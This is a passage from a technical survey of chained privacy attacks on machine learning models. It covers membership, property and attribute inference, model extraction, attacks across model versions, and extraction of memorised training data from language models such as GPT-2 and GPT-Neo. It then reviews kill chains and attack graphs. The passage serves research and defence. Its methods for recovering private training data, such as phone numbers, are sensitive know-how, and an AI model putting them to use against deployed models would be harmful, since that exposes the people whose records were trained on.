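This result gives only an upper bound on the attacker's advantage. Its proof splits a mixture attack in two, but does not show how to combine two good attacks into one. The bound can also be far too high. Suppose one hospital has 50% women and another 60%, the records contain only the patient's sex, and the model is again the number of women. The property advantage is almost 1, so the bound rules out nothing. But an attacker who knows that the data came from the hospital with 60% women can do no better than flag the women. This flags 60% of members and 50% of non-members,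 which gives an advantage of 0.10. Knowing the population helps the attacker only to the extent that a single record reveals which population it came from.

The same limit applies to the hospital attacker. If 60% of the training patients are women, compared with half of the people in the billing file, each woman's chance of being in the training data rises from 10% to 12%, and each man's falls to 8%. For an attack that flags 2% of members and 0.1% of non-members, precision among women then rises from 69% to 73%. Knowing the patients' home districts could help the attacker much more. If half the training patients come from a district with only 1,000 people in the billing file, each of those people has a 50% chance of being in the training data, and about 95% of the flags in that district are correct.

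### Measurements on data with built-in differences

Humphries and colleagues tested how much such differences help existing membership attacks. They trained small neural networks on six real datasets, taking the members from one population and the non-members from another. They then ran the loss-threshold attack of Yeom and colleagues and, where they had enough data, the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. For comparison, they pooled the members and non-members, split them again at random, and repeated the test.

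The attacks used no information about how the populations differed, so they were not chained. An attacker with that information might do even better. *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release* (2026) found this advantage for published statistics, where an attack that used the dependencies between attributes in the population beat attacks that used only the frequency of each attribute value.

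The largest effect came from an artificial split. Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort census records into two dissimilar groups, then trained on one group and used the other as non-members. The attacks came close to an advantage of 1, even against models trained with differential privacy at ε = 1. In the ordinary membership game, they proved that the advantage is at most

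(*e*^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (*e*^ε + 1)

which is about 0.46 for ε = 1. The limit doesn't carry over to the mixture game because differential privacy restricts the influence of one record, and here thousands of similar records shape the model together.

Splits that might occur in practice had smaller effects, but the attacks still did better than on shuffled data against models trained on heart patients from one of four hospitals and a model trained on students from one of two Portuguese schools. The attacks improved less against a model trained on patients from one health region of Texas.

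In another test, the members and non-members came from two datasets that different researchers had extracted from US census data. Even with only the ten fields that both datasets contain, the attacks did considerably better than on shuffled data. If the members and non-members in a test were collected differently, a membership attack can succeed by detecting that difference.

Humphries and colleagues also varied the share of men in the training data while keeping the non-members half men and half women. They removed the gender field so the attacks couldn't use it directly. A model trained only on women, with very strong differential privacy (ε = 0.01), was about as exposed to the attacks as an unprotected model trained on balanced data.

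When at least 75% of the training records were of men, the advantage could be negative. The models predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, and in this dataset that is easier to predict for women. Even a model trained only on men was more accurate on the non-members, half of whom were women, so the threshold attack tended to mistake non-members for members. An attacker could turn an advantage of −0.1 into +0.1 by reversing every answer, and an estimate of the share of men in the training data would help them judge when to do so.

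Most of the advantage in the gender tests probably had little to do with membership itself. The models were about as accurate on new people with the same gender mix as on the people in the training data, especially when differential privacy was strong. This suggests that *a* − *b* was small and most of the advantage came from *b* − *c*. Such an attack would also flag many people who merely resemble the training patients. That might suit an attacker who wants to know who has an illness, but the attack's success is weak evidence that the model leaks individual records. A developer who tests a model only on new records from the same source would miss the problem.

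### Generated faces

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, ran an actual chain from property inference to membership inference. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new examples, such as pictures of faces, that resemble its training data. The chain has three steps:

1. The attacker generates many faces, labels them with a gender classifier, and uses the share of men as an estimate for the training data.
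2. The attacker measures how closely the GAN can reproduce a target photo, compared with another GAN that the attacker has trained. An unusually close match suggests that the photo was in the training data.
3. The attacker adjusts the threshold for calling a photo a member by adding λ(2*P* − 1), where *P* is the estimated share of the training data with the same gender as the person in the photo, and λ sets the size of the adjustment.

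The property stage worked well on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. For a GAN trained on 2,048 photos, 30% of which showed men, Zhou and colleagues set λ to 2, which raised the threshold by 0.8 for women and lowered it by 0.8 for men. The AUC of the membership attack rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

Gender alone could account for most of that result. If half the non-members were men, an attacker who skipped the second step and ranked every woman above every man would get an AUC of 0.60. If only 30% of the non-members were men, as in the training data, gender would not help. The gain therefore depends on which non-members the experimenter chooses, as in the mixture game.

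The chain still works with some errors in the property estimate. The AUC barely changed when the estimate was below the true 30%, but the gain disappeared as the estimate approached 50%. This is probably because, with such a large adjustment, the attacker mainly needs to know which gender is in the majority.

On another face dataset, Zhou and colleagues used an off-the-shelf gender classifier that often mistook women for men. The property attack then estimated that 59% of the training photos were of men, when the true figure was 30%. An attacker who used that estimate in the third step would favour the wrong gender and would probably do worse than with no property stage.

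### Four compositions in the CoAT toolkit

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of combinations with a toolkit called CoAT, short for "Composition of Attacks". In their terms, a support attack supplies information and a primary attack uses it. They sort combinations by when the support attack helps:

- At the preparation level, it helps the attacker set up the primary attack, for example by choosing better data to train it on.
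- At the execution level, it gives the primary attack an extra signal while it runs.
- At the evaluation level, it corrects the primary attack's results afterwards.

They left out attacks that interfere with training. They also left out model extraction, which they treat as a change in the attacker's access rather than as a composition.

The experiments used three image datasets and three standard neural network architectures (DenseNet121, ResNet18 and VGG19). The faces again came from CelebA. CIFAR10 contains small pictures in ten classes, such as animals and vehicles, and Places contains photos of 20 kinds of scene. The property was the share of faces with arched eyebrows in CelebA, of pictures showing animals in CIFAR10, or of indoor scenes in Places.

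The table shows the accuracy of each combination for ResNet18 on CIFAR10, which Liu and colleagues use as their main example.

| Support attack | Primary attack | Level | Primary attack alone | With support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property inference | Attribute inference | Preparation | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Adversarial examples | Membership inference | Execution | 0.664 | 0.851 |
| Adversarial examples | Property inference | Execution | 0.890 | 0.960 |
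| Property inference | Membership inference | Evaluation | 0.631 | 0.669 |

The attribute attack in these tests starts with the model's parameters and a complete image, rather than a record with a missing field. The attacker runs the image through the model and uses a small classifier to predict the attribute from the activations in the second-to-last layer. Property inference helps the attacker choose examples for training this classifier. If the property attack estimates that a share *p* of the target's training data has some attribute value, with confidence *c*, the attacker samples examples with that value in proportion to *c*(1 − *p*), which gives rarer values more weight.

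An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. Changing a model's answer tends to take a larger alteration for an image from its training data than for other images. Liu and colleagues measured the size of the alteration needed for each image and gave it to the membership attack as an extra input.

They did the same for property inference, reasoning that models trained on different mixes of data differ in how easily small alterations fool them. The basic attack uses shadow models trained on different mixes, as in the running example. With 100 shadow models, adding the alteration sizes raised the attack's accuracy from 0.890 to 0.960. Without them, the same improvement would have taken at least 300 more shadow models.

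For the last combination, Liu and colleagues adapted the threshold adjustment from the work on GANs. They added λ(*P* − 0.5) to the membership score, where *P* is the estimated share of the training data that has the same property as the target image. Zhou and colleagues used the same λ for every photo, but Liu and colleagues trained another network to choose λ for each image from the target model's output.

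### How much the support attacks contribute

The gains from adversarial examples are more credible because accuracy rose for all nine pairs of dataset and architecture, by between 0.02 and 0.13. The rise from 0.890 to 0.960 could be due to chance on its own, since Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of property inference on only 100 models and the difference is seven correct answers.

Some of the gains in membership inference look too large. In white-box tests on CIFAR10, adversarial examples raised the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% from less than 2% to between 87% and 90%. When Liu and colleagues added the same kind of information to LiRA, which is usually a much stronger attack, the share for ResNet18 rose only from 12% to 14%. That difference needs an explanation before anyone relies on the larger figure.

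The jump in attribute accuracy from 0.500 to 0.894 is misleading. The unassisted attack, which scored 0.500, had an F1 score of 0.667. An attack that labels every image positive, when half of them are, has a precision of 0.5 and a true positive rate of 1, and the harmonic mean of these is an F1 score of 0.667. The unassisted attack was almost certainly giving the same answer for every image. Much of the gain comes from fixing this failure, as the results for the other datasets and architectures suggest. Each cell gives the accuracy without and with property inference.

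| Architecture | CelebA | CIFAR10 | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.712 → 0.780 | 0.911 → 0.929 | 0.500 → 0.921 |
| ResNet18 | 0.736 → 0.772 | 0.500 → 0.894 | 0.500 → 0.895 |
| VGG19 | 0.664 → 0.747 | 0.905 → 0.921 | 0.910 → 0.937 |

On CIFAR10 and Places, property inference added less than 0.03 where the unassisted attack worked. The attribute is also barely hidden there. A model that sorts pictures into cats, trucks and so on has to learn which ones show animals, and an attacker could infer this from its ordinary predictions. On CelebA, the attribute is arched eyebrows, which is at least separate from what the models were trained to predict, so the gains of 0.04 to 0.08 on that dataset are the best evidence in the study that property inference helps.

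Even those gains may not require a property attack. Liu and colleagues ran the attribute attacks on models trained on balanced data, in which half the images had the attribute. A correct property attack would report a share of 50%, and the sampling rule would then weight both attribute values equally. An attacker could get the same weighting without learning anything about the target, by using equal numbers of examples with and without the attribute. Liu and colleagues didn't test this method, so their results don't show whether the property attack contributed anything.

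The gain in membership accuracy from 0.631 to 0.669 has a similar problem. If the training data are balanced, *P* is 0.5 and the adjustment λ(*P* − 0.5) is zero for every image, so the improvement must come from something else, such as errors in the estimate of *P* or differences between training runs. If the models were trained on the 2:8 mix that Liu and colleagues used for property inference, an attacker could do almost as well without a membership attack. Flagging every image with the more common property would catch 80% of members and wrongly flag half the non-members in a balanced test set, for an accuracy of 0.65.

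Liu and colleagues acknowledge that property inference often improves membership inference only slightly, because it gives general information but little detail about each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the assisted attacks found at most 1.5% of members in models trained without differential privacy.

The baselines also vary widely between experiments. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, LiRA alone found 12% of members at that false positive rate in the tests with adversarial examples, but only 0.2% in the tests with property inference. That gap is far larger than any gain from property inference.

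### Chains of three attacks

Liu and colleagues also linked three attacks, using adversarial examples to improve property inference, which then supports attribute or membership inference. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, attribute inference had an accuracy of 0.500 alone, 0.894 with property inference, and 0.901 when adversarial examples were added as well. For VGG19 on Places, the corresponding accuracies for membership inference were 0.630, 0.647 and 0.652.

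Adding adversarial examples to the attribute chain raised its accuracy in six of the nine pairs of dataset and architecture and lowered it in three. The average change was +0.004, and changes ranged from −0.018 to +0.017, so the extra stage made no clear difference.

The three-stage chain looks much better than this when compared with the unassisted attack, because the unassisted attack scored exactly 0.500 in seven of the nine cases, but in only three in the two-stage experiment. For VGG19 on CIFAR10, for example, the unassisted attack scored 0.905 in one experiment and 0.500 in the other.

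According to Liu and colleagues, the extra stage had little effect because the attribute attack uses the property attack's confidence, which was already above 0.95 with 1,000 shadow models for each mix. Adversarial examples made the property attack more accurate but hardly changed its confidence, so the attribute attack received almost the same input as before. Liu and colleagues also ran the two-stage combinations on models trained with differential privacy.

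## Chains across queries, model copies and model versions

The attacker in the running example queries one version of one model. A real attacker might also copy the model, save answers from an older version, query a second model trained on the same patients, or test thousands of people together. Each of these can strengthen a chain without adding a new type of attack.

### Copying the model

Model extraction gives the attacker a copy of the model whose parameters they can read. They can then run white-box attacks on the copy and query it without the API's limits. To make the copy, they send their own data to the API and train a new model to reproduce the API's answers. They need data that resemble the original model's training data, enough queries and usually knowledge of the original model's architecture.

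Model extraction is a stage in an attack chain because the next attack takes the copied model as its input, although Liu and colleagues left extraction out of the CoAT toolkit. The copy has to preserve the properties of the original that the next attack relies on.

Extracting a copy of a model first may not help with membership inference. In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2022) ran extraction, membership inference and two other attacks against 20 image classifiers, covering five architectures and four datasets. They scored extraction by agreement, the share of test images that the copy and the original label the same way. Models that were more vulnerable to membership inference were harder to copy (correlation −0.82). For the ResNet18 architecture, agreement was 0.927 on simple pictures of clothing but only 0.524 on varied photos of animals and vehicles, where membership inference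 worked much better.

Overfitting explains both results. Every model labelled all its training images correctly, but the two ResNet18 models correctly labelled only 91% of new clothing pictures and 52% of new photos. Overfitting helps membership inference but hinders extraction, because someone copying the model usually doesn't have the training images, so the copy learns only how the model behaves on other data. The correlation partly reflects differences between the datasets, but the same pattern appeared within a dataset, where membership inference improved and extraction got worse as training went from 10 to 100 passes through the data.

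In the ML-DOCTOR experiments, Liu and colleagues ran each attack separately and never tried membership inference on an extracted copy. White-box access to the original model usually improved membership inference, but a copy has different parameters and has memorised the attacker's data. Extraction is more promising when the model is simple enough for the attacker to recover its actual parameters, as Pareja Monturiol and colleagues did for the LORIS cancer model. Against a large neural network, the attacker may do better to keep running membership inference on the original.

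### Comparing an old version with a new one

Suppose the hospital group updates its model every month with new patients. An attacker who saved the old model's answers can see how they changed. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses averages to explain why this helps. If a hospital publishes the average record of 1,000 patients, and later the average of those patients and ten more, anyone can find the average of the ten by subtracting the totals. It is much easier to tell whether someone contributed to an average of ten people than to an average of 1,010.

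For a machine learning model, the attacker computes a membership score *s* for the same record on both versions, using the loss or LiRA, and combines the scores in one of two ways:

difference = *s*(new) − *s*(old)

ratio = (*s*(new) + *c*) / (*s*(old) + *c*)

The constant *c* > 0 avoids division by a number close to zero. Neither formula is always better. If the score is the loss, a large drop suggests that the record was in the update. The old score is a baseline for that record, so the attacker doesn't mistake an easy record for a member.

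The table gives the accuracy of the best loss-based attack without and with the old model version. Random guessing would score 0.5. The developer can update the model on the new records alone or on old and new records together.

| Records added | Updated on new records only | Updated on all records |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clothing images | 0.53 → 0.72 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| 250 small photos | 0.53 → 0.68 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
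| 250 shopping records | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.55 |
| 10 film reviews | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.50 → 0.58 |

When Jagielski and colleagues also allowed LiRA scores, accuracy on the clothing images rose from 52% to 79%. With 320 new images instead of ten, the attack reached 70%.

The attacker has to keep the scores, because reducing a score to a yes or no can destroy all the information that a stage could have passed on. Jagielski and colleagues proved that if an attack gives only a yes or no for each version, the old answer is useless and the best guess is always the new answer, under two reasonable assumptions. The first is that the attack on the old version labels new patients and strangers as members equally often, since neither group was in the old data. The second is that, whatever the old answer was, the attack on the new version labels new patients as members more often than it does strangers.

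If a model is updated several times, the attacker can also guess when someone's record was added to the training data, which for a medical study might reveal when they fell ill. After eight updates to a photo classifier, an attacker could correctly determine whether a record had been added, and in which update, 38% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing.

Updates can expose more when the new data are unlike the old. In one test, a model that distinguished cats from aeroplanes received an update with pictures of birds and cars. The attack's accuracy was 0.69 when these new subjects made up the whole update and 0.56 when they made up a fifth of it. The members and non-members came from the same mix of pictures, so the attack was not detecting which population a record came from, the effect described in the previous section. The model had to change a lot to fit the new pictures, and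 it overfitted to them.

The attacker needs each person's record, including the outcome the model predicts, and must have queried the old version before the developer replaced it. In practice, they need the list of people before the replacement, unless the old version remains available.

### Querying several models trained on the same records

A hospital group might use the same 1,000 patients to train one model for length of stay and another for readmission. Each model gives the attacker a separate membership signal. Suppose there are three such models, and each one's answer is twice as probable if a person is a member. If the signals are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to eight. A person with an initial 10% chance of membership then has a 47% chance, compared with 18% if the attacker queries only one model.

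Real signals overlap, because a record that is unusual for one model is often unusual for another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability*, describe the gain from *k* models by

α = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ *w*ⱼ ρᵢⱼ

where *w*ᵢ is the strength of model *i*'s leak and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the leaks of models *i* and *j*. For three equally leaky models, α is 3 if the leaks are uncorrelated, 1.5 if each correlation is 0.5, and 1 if the leaks are identical.

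Their attack, PRIME, works like this:

1. The attacker trains five shadow models for each task. The first shadow model for every task uses the same training records, as does the second, and so on, so each record is a member for all the tasks or for none.
2. For each record, the attacker collects every model's prediction, its error and some measure of its confidence, and joins them into one list of numbers.
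3. A classifier learns from the shadow models which lists belong to members.
4. The attacker queries the real models about a person and gives the combined list to the classifier.

The table compares PRIME with the best attack on a single model.

| Data | What the three models predict | Accuracy, best single → all three | AUC, best single → all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (faces) | Age, gender, race | 0.734 → 0.869 | 0.793 → 0.925 |
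| CelebA (faces) | Gender, open mouth, big nose | 0.591 → 0.661 | 0.649 → 0.732 |
| FairFace (faces) | Age, gender, race | 0.703 → 0.804 | 0.758 → 0.863 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | Diagnosis, age, place on body | 0.748 → 0.806 | 0.829 → 0.886 |
| Blog posts | Author's gender, age, star sign | 0.787 → 0.864 | 0.832 → 0.888 |

The gains are consistent but look smaller to an attacker who wants few false alarms. On UTKFace, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best single-model attack found 5.1% of members and PRIME found 10.5%. If one candidate in ten is a member, PRIME raises precision from 36% to 54%.

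Some of these models would be poor products. The model that predicted where on the body a skin lesion was got only 29% of its predictions right, yet it leaked more than the other two models trained on those images. The leakiest model trained on blog posts predicted star signs. A model can hardly learn someone's star sign from their writing, so it probably memorised the answers.

The evidence that dissimilar models add more is weaker than it looks. Huang and colleagues paired the CelebA gender model with one other model at a time. The AUC rose by 0.158 with the big-nose model, whose internal representation of the images differed most, and by only 0.017 with a model that detects hats. But in the main experiment, the big-nose model alone had an AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.521 for the gender model. If those figures also apply here, the pair reached about 0.68, and most of the gain came from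 adding a leakier model.

In another CelebA test, the AUC rose steadily from 0.656 with three models to 0.782 with six. The first three models had an AUC of 0.732 in the table. This difference between experiments is larger than the gain from adding any one model, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

The attacker has to know that the models share training data, which developers often state in the documentation. They also need data similar to the training data for the shadow models, and they need the true answer for every task. The hospital attacker has everyone's length of stay but would also need their readmissions.

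### Using guesses about some people to judge others

Most membership attacks score each record separately. But suppose two people in the billing file have nearly identical records and the model is unusually confident about both. At least one of them was probably in the training data. If the attacker learns that one was, the other becomes less likely to have been, because the first record's presence already explains the model's confidence about both.

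Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks*, use such dependencies in an attack that feeds its own results back into itself:

1. Train shadow models on random samples of the candidates and run an ordinary attack, such as LiRA, on the target.
2. Pick out the records with the most extreme scores as "anchors", and treat them as known members or known non-members.
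3. Train new shadow models that always include the anchor members and always leave out the anchor non-members.
4. Attack again and look for more anchors. Stop after ten rounds, or sooner if a round finds too few new ones.
5. Score every record again, using the shadow models from all the rounds.

The attacker sets the score thresholds for anchors by first attacking one of the shadow models, whose members they know. A record counts as an anchor member if it scores higher than every non-member in that test, and as an anchor non-member if it scores lower than the test's tenth-lowest-scoring member.

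The table shows the percentage of members found by LiRA alone and by the cascade built on it.

| Data | At a false positive rate of 0.001% | At a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.12 → 0.77 | 1.23 → 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 2.64 → 3.86 | 8.45 → 9.71 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 23.15 → 36.74 | 37.62 → 45.37 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 1.26 → 2.08 | 11.33 → 15.64 |
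| Texas (hospital records) | 10.28 → 17.34 | 24.24 → 27.38 |

The sixfold gain on MNIST is less dramatic in absolute numbers. There were 60,000 candidates, half of them members, so a false positive rate of 0.001% allows less than one false alarm. At that rate, LiRA found about 36 members and the cascade about 230. With 30 false alarms allowed, LiRA found about 370 and the cascade about 630.

To check that the gain came from testing records together, Du and colleagues split the MNIST candidates into smaller groups and attacked each group separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the cascade found 2.10% of members when it tested all 60,000 candidates together, 1.70% in groups of 1,000 and 1.45% in groups of 100. Testing one record at a time gave 1.23%, the same as LiRA.

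Mislabelled anchors can cancel the benefit. Du and colleagues relaxed the threshold for non-members so that the attack chose 2,437 anchors on MNIST instead of 1,310. The share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 2.10% to 1.20%, slightly below LiRA alone. Some of the extra anchors labelled as non-members were members, and every later shadow model was trained without them.

The full attack took five to seven times as long as LiRA. For CIFAR-100, it took 71 hours on eight high-end processors, compared with 10 hours for LiRA. A reduced version with 64 shadow models per round still beat LiRA when both used the same computing time.

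In these experiments, the attacker also started with every record in the target's training set, mixed with an equal number of non-members, and only had to tell the two apart. The hospital attacker's billing file also covers all 1,000 training patients, but only one in ten people on it is a member, and the alcohol field is missing for everyone. Anchors would be harder to find, and the attacker would have to guess that field before training any shadow models on these people.

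### Filtering text from language models

Membership inference can also help an attacker recover training data they don't already have. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) recounts that Carlini and colleagues introduced this chain for language models in 2021. They generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, then used membership scores to pick out passages it had probably memorised.

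*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) points out that membership inference needs candidate records, while data extraction needs a way to check whether the extracted text is genuine. In a chain, extraction supplies the candidates and membership inference checks them. Researchers can instead check extracted text against the training data. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), for example, the attacker gives the model the start of a DNA sequence to continue, and the evaluators compare the result with the training data. A real attacker without that data would have to rely on a membership score.

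Al Sahili and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters when ranking a model's candidate continuations. They gave GPT-Neo the first half of each of 1,000 passages that appeared once in its training data, generated 20 possible continuations of each, and ranked them with 11 scores. The simplest score, the probability that the model assigns to the continuation, ranked the exact original text first for 50.8% of the passages. The best of the others reached 51.0%. On eight models of different sizes, the best score never improved on the simplest by more than half a percentage point. This is probably because the model generated all the candidates, so its probabilities already reflect most of what it memorized.

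A separate confirmation step helped more. The attacker takes the top continuation for each passage and accepts it only if its membership score is high enough. The best score compares how probable the continuation is with and without the text before it. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong continuations, this score kept 41% of the correct ones, compared with 37% for plain probability. About half the continuations were correct before filtering, so with either score nearly 90% of the accepted ones are correct, but the attacker discards more than half of the correct ones. The passages came from a benchmark designed to be fairly easy, so an attacker would probably get more false results elsewhere.

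Models fine-tuned on private data are more exposed. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on company emails and prompted them with the text before a phone number. The models completed 34% and 45% of the numbers that had appeared only once in the fine-tuning data. Plain probability also separated correct numbers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models. The earlier *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) recovered more than half of a fine-tuning dataset by generating 20 continuations per example.

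Researchers continue to propose better filters. *AttenMIA* (2026) ranks generated text by the model's attention signals, which show how it relates words to one another, but the attacker needs white-box access. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) suggests filtering extracted text with its attack, which found 83% of members at a false positive rate of 1% on a fine-tuned GPT-2. The attack might not work as well as a filter as that figure implies, because in tests by Al Sahili and colleagues, ReCaLL, a score that had done very well on standard membership benchmarks, was worse than plain probability at confirming extracted text.

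The chain can also run in the other direction, with attackers using generated text to infer membership. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) tests whether a passage was in the training data by giving the model the start of the passage and measuring how much of the rest appears in the continuations. The attacker needs the passage and the model's text output, but no probabilities. The attack tends to improve as the attacker generates more continuations. It worked less well on GPT-4o than on older OpenAI models. However, *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) cites evidence that models still hold memorised text after later training meant to make that text harder to extract.

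## What kill chains, attack trees and attack graphs assume

People who defend computer networks have drawn diagrams of multi-step attacks since at least the early 1990s. Their main tools, the kill chain, the attack tree and the attack graph, come from the study of intrusion, in which an attacker breaks into one computer, uses it to reach others, and then steals or damages something. Each step of an intrusion either works or fails, and the intruder can usually tell which. Researchers have since applied these tools to machine learning, where some steps can partly succeed or leave the attacker unsure whether they worked.

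### Kill chains

A kill chain is a list of stages that an attacker must complete in order. The term comes from US military doctrine, in which the stages of hitting a target are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms company Lockheed Martin adapted the idea to well-funded groups that attack the same organisations for years. Their version has seven stages:

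1. Reconnaissance. The attacker picks targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization. The attacker hides a malicious program in an ordinary-looking file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery. The attacker gets the file to the victim, usually by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation. The hidden code runs, often by using a flaw in the victim's software.
5. Installation. The code installs a program that gives the attacker lasting access.
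6. Command and control. The infected computer contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker takes control of it.
7. Actions on objectives. The attacker copies data, causes damage or moves on to other computers.

The attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one group. In December, the defenders block the delivery of a file and find that it contains a previously unknown exploit (a way of using a software flaw). In March, the attackers get past those defences with a new kind of file and a new delivery route, but they reuse the exploit, and the attempt fails. Because the stages happen in a fixed order, a defender who finds malware at the installation stage also knows that the four earlier stages succeeded and can look for traces of them.

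*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the kill chain as an idealisation that attackers don't always follow, and presents MITRE ATT&CK as the better framework. ATT&CK is a catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as "initial access" and "lateral movement". An attacker can skip tactics or move back and forth between them, so blocking one tactic stops the attack only if the attacker has no way around it.

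### Attack trees

An attack tree shows the ways around. Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, trace the idea to the "threat logic trees" of 1991, and Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) made it popular. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the root and splits it into subgoals, and then splits those until only basic actions are left. There are three common kinds of split:

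- OR: the attacker needs at least one of the subgoals.
- AND: the attacker needs all of them.
- Sequential AND: the attacker needs all of them, in a given order.

The analyst has to know the attacker's goal before drawing an attack tree. *Towards Efficient Attack Tree Generation from Attack Graphs for Unobservable Target Analysis* (Eze, Ali and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenders often see only a few of an intruder's actions and have to guess the goal. The operator of a prediction API also has to guess, because thousands of queries from one account could be an attempt to copy the model, an attempt to find out who was in its training data, or ordinary use.

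Nodes can carry numbers as well as labels. In a patent filed in 1996, Schneier allows either yes-or-no values, such as feasible or infeasible, or continuous ones, such as cost, time or probability. If the subgoals have probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ of success, the usual rules are

AND: ∏ *p*ᵢ

OR: 1 − ∏ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of reaching a hospital's patient database through a software flaw and a 20% chance of reaching it with a stolen password. If the intruder tries both, the OR rule gives a 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44% chance of reaching the database. If the intruder then has a 50% chance of copying the data out unnoticed, the AND rule gives a 0.44 × 0.5 = 22% chance that the whole attack succeeds.

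Both rules require the steps to be independent, meaning that the success of one doesn't change the odds of another. Suppose both routes to the database start with a break-in to the hospital's internal network, which works half the time. If it succeeds, the software flaw works 60% of the time and the password 40%. The routes still have overall chances of 30% and 20%, as before. But the chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6) = 38%, not 44%, because both fail when the break-in fails.

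Dependence can also make an attack more likely than the rules suggest. If an intruder needs to control two servers and has a 50% chance with each, the AND rule gives a 25% chance of controlling both. If the servers run the same software, so that the exploit works on both or neither, the true chance is 50%. For steps in sequence, an analyst can avoid this problem by multiplying conditional probabilities, where each is the chance that a step works given that all the earlier ones did.

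The OR rule also requires that the attacker try every option. In the first example, an intruder who can make only one attempt, perhaps because a failure would raise the alarm, has at most a 30% chance of reaching the database.

Each node in a tree can have only one parent, as Unger and colleagues note. The break-in to the internal network is a step in two routes, so the tree has to show it twice, and a program that applies the rules mechanically will treat it as two separate events. A directed acyclic graph, whose arrows never form a loop, can show it once with an arrow to each route.

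### Attack graphs

Attack graphs take this approach for whole networks. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) reviews 70 types of attack graph. In some, each node represents a complete state of the network, and in others it represents a single condition, such as "the attacker has an account on this machine".

Graphs of complete states grow very quickly. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik cite a test with five computers and eight exploits, in which the software took two hours to produce a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Each state consisted of 229 yes-or-no facts, so a graph with one node per fact would need at most 229 nodes.

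Ammann and colleagues describe each exploit by its preconditions, which the attacker needs beforehand, and its postconditions, which the attacker has afterwards. One of their examples uses rcp, a program for copying files between computers. The attacker must be able to run commands on a machine that has rcp, that machine must have a network connection to the victim, and the victim must trust it. If all of this is true, the attacker can put any file on the victim's computer, including programs for the next exploit. An analyst can find everything within the attacker's reach as follows:

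1. List the conditions that are true at the start.
2. Find every exploit whose preconditions are all on the list, and add its postconditions.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing new.

If the attacker's goal is on the final list, the attacker can reach it. The method relies on monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses a capability once gained. No exploit can make a condition false again or require a condition to be false. The list therefore only grows, so the procedure stops after at most one round per condition, and the work grows polynomially with the size of the network. Without monotonicity, the order of the exploits could matter, and the analyst might have to check exponentially many sequences.

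Some exploits break the assumption. One that forwards traffic through an intermediate computer uses up a port there, which the attacker may need for something else. Ammann and colleagues argue that the model is close enough because a clever attacker can switch the port back and forth. Another exploit installs a patch that keeps other attackers out, but this doesn't hinder the attacker who is already in. Ammann and colleagues' laboratory had been encoding exploits from training courses for professional security testers for over a year and had found no worse exceptions. They don't model the attacker getting caught.

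Critics find the assumption that attackers never lose ground too restrictive. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* argues that monotonic methods, which make this assumption, can't represent some real situations, and proposes a method that can. Attackers can also lose ground in the simulation Nyberg and Johnson (2023) describe in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*. When a defender switches on a defence, such as encrypting a file, the attacker loses the steps it protects, even those already taken.

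### Bayesian attack graphs

An ordinary attack graph shows whether an attacker can reach a goal, but not how likely that is. An early tool, described by Phillips and Swiler in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, looked for paths that had a high probability of success or required little effort from the attacker. A Bayesian attack graph lets defenders calculate a probability for every node. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues consider this approach suitable because defenders are uncertain about what an attacker will do.

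In the version by Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, each node is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the attacker has a user account on this machine". A node's parents are the conditions from which an attacker can reach it. Each node with parents has a conditional probability table, which gives the chance that the statement is true for every combination of its parents. If *p*ᵢ is the chance that the exploit leading from parent *i* works, the entries are:

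- AND node: ∏ *p*ᵢ if all the parents are true, and 0 otherwise.
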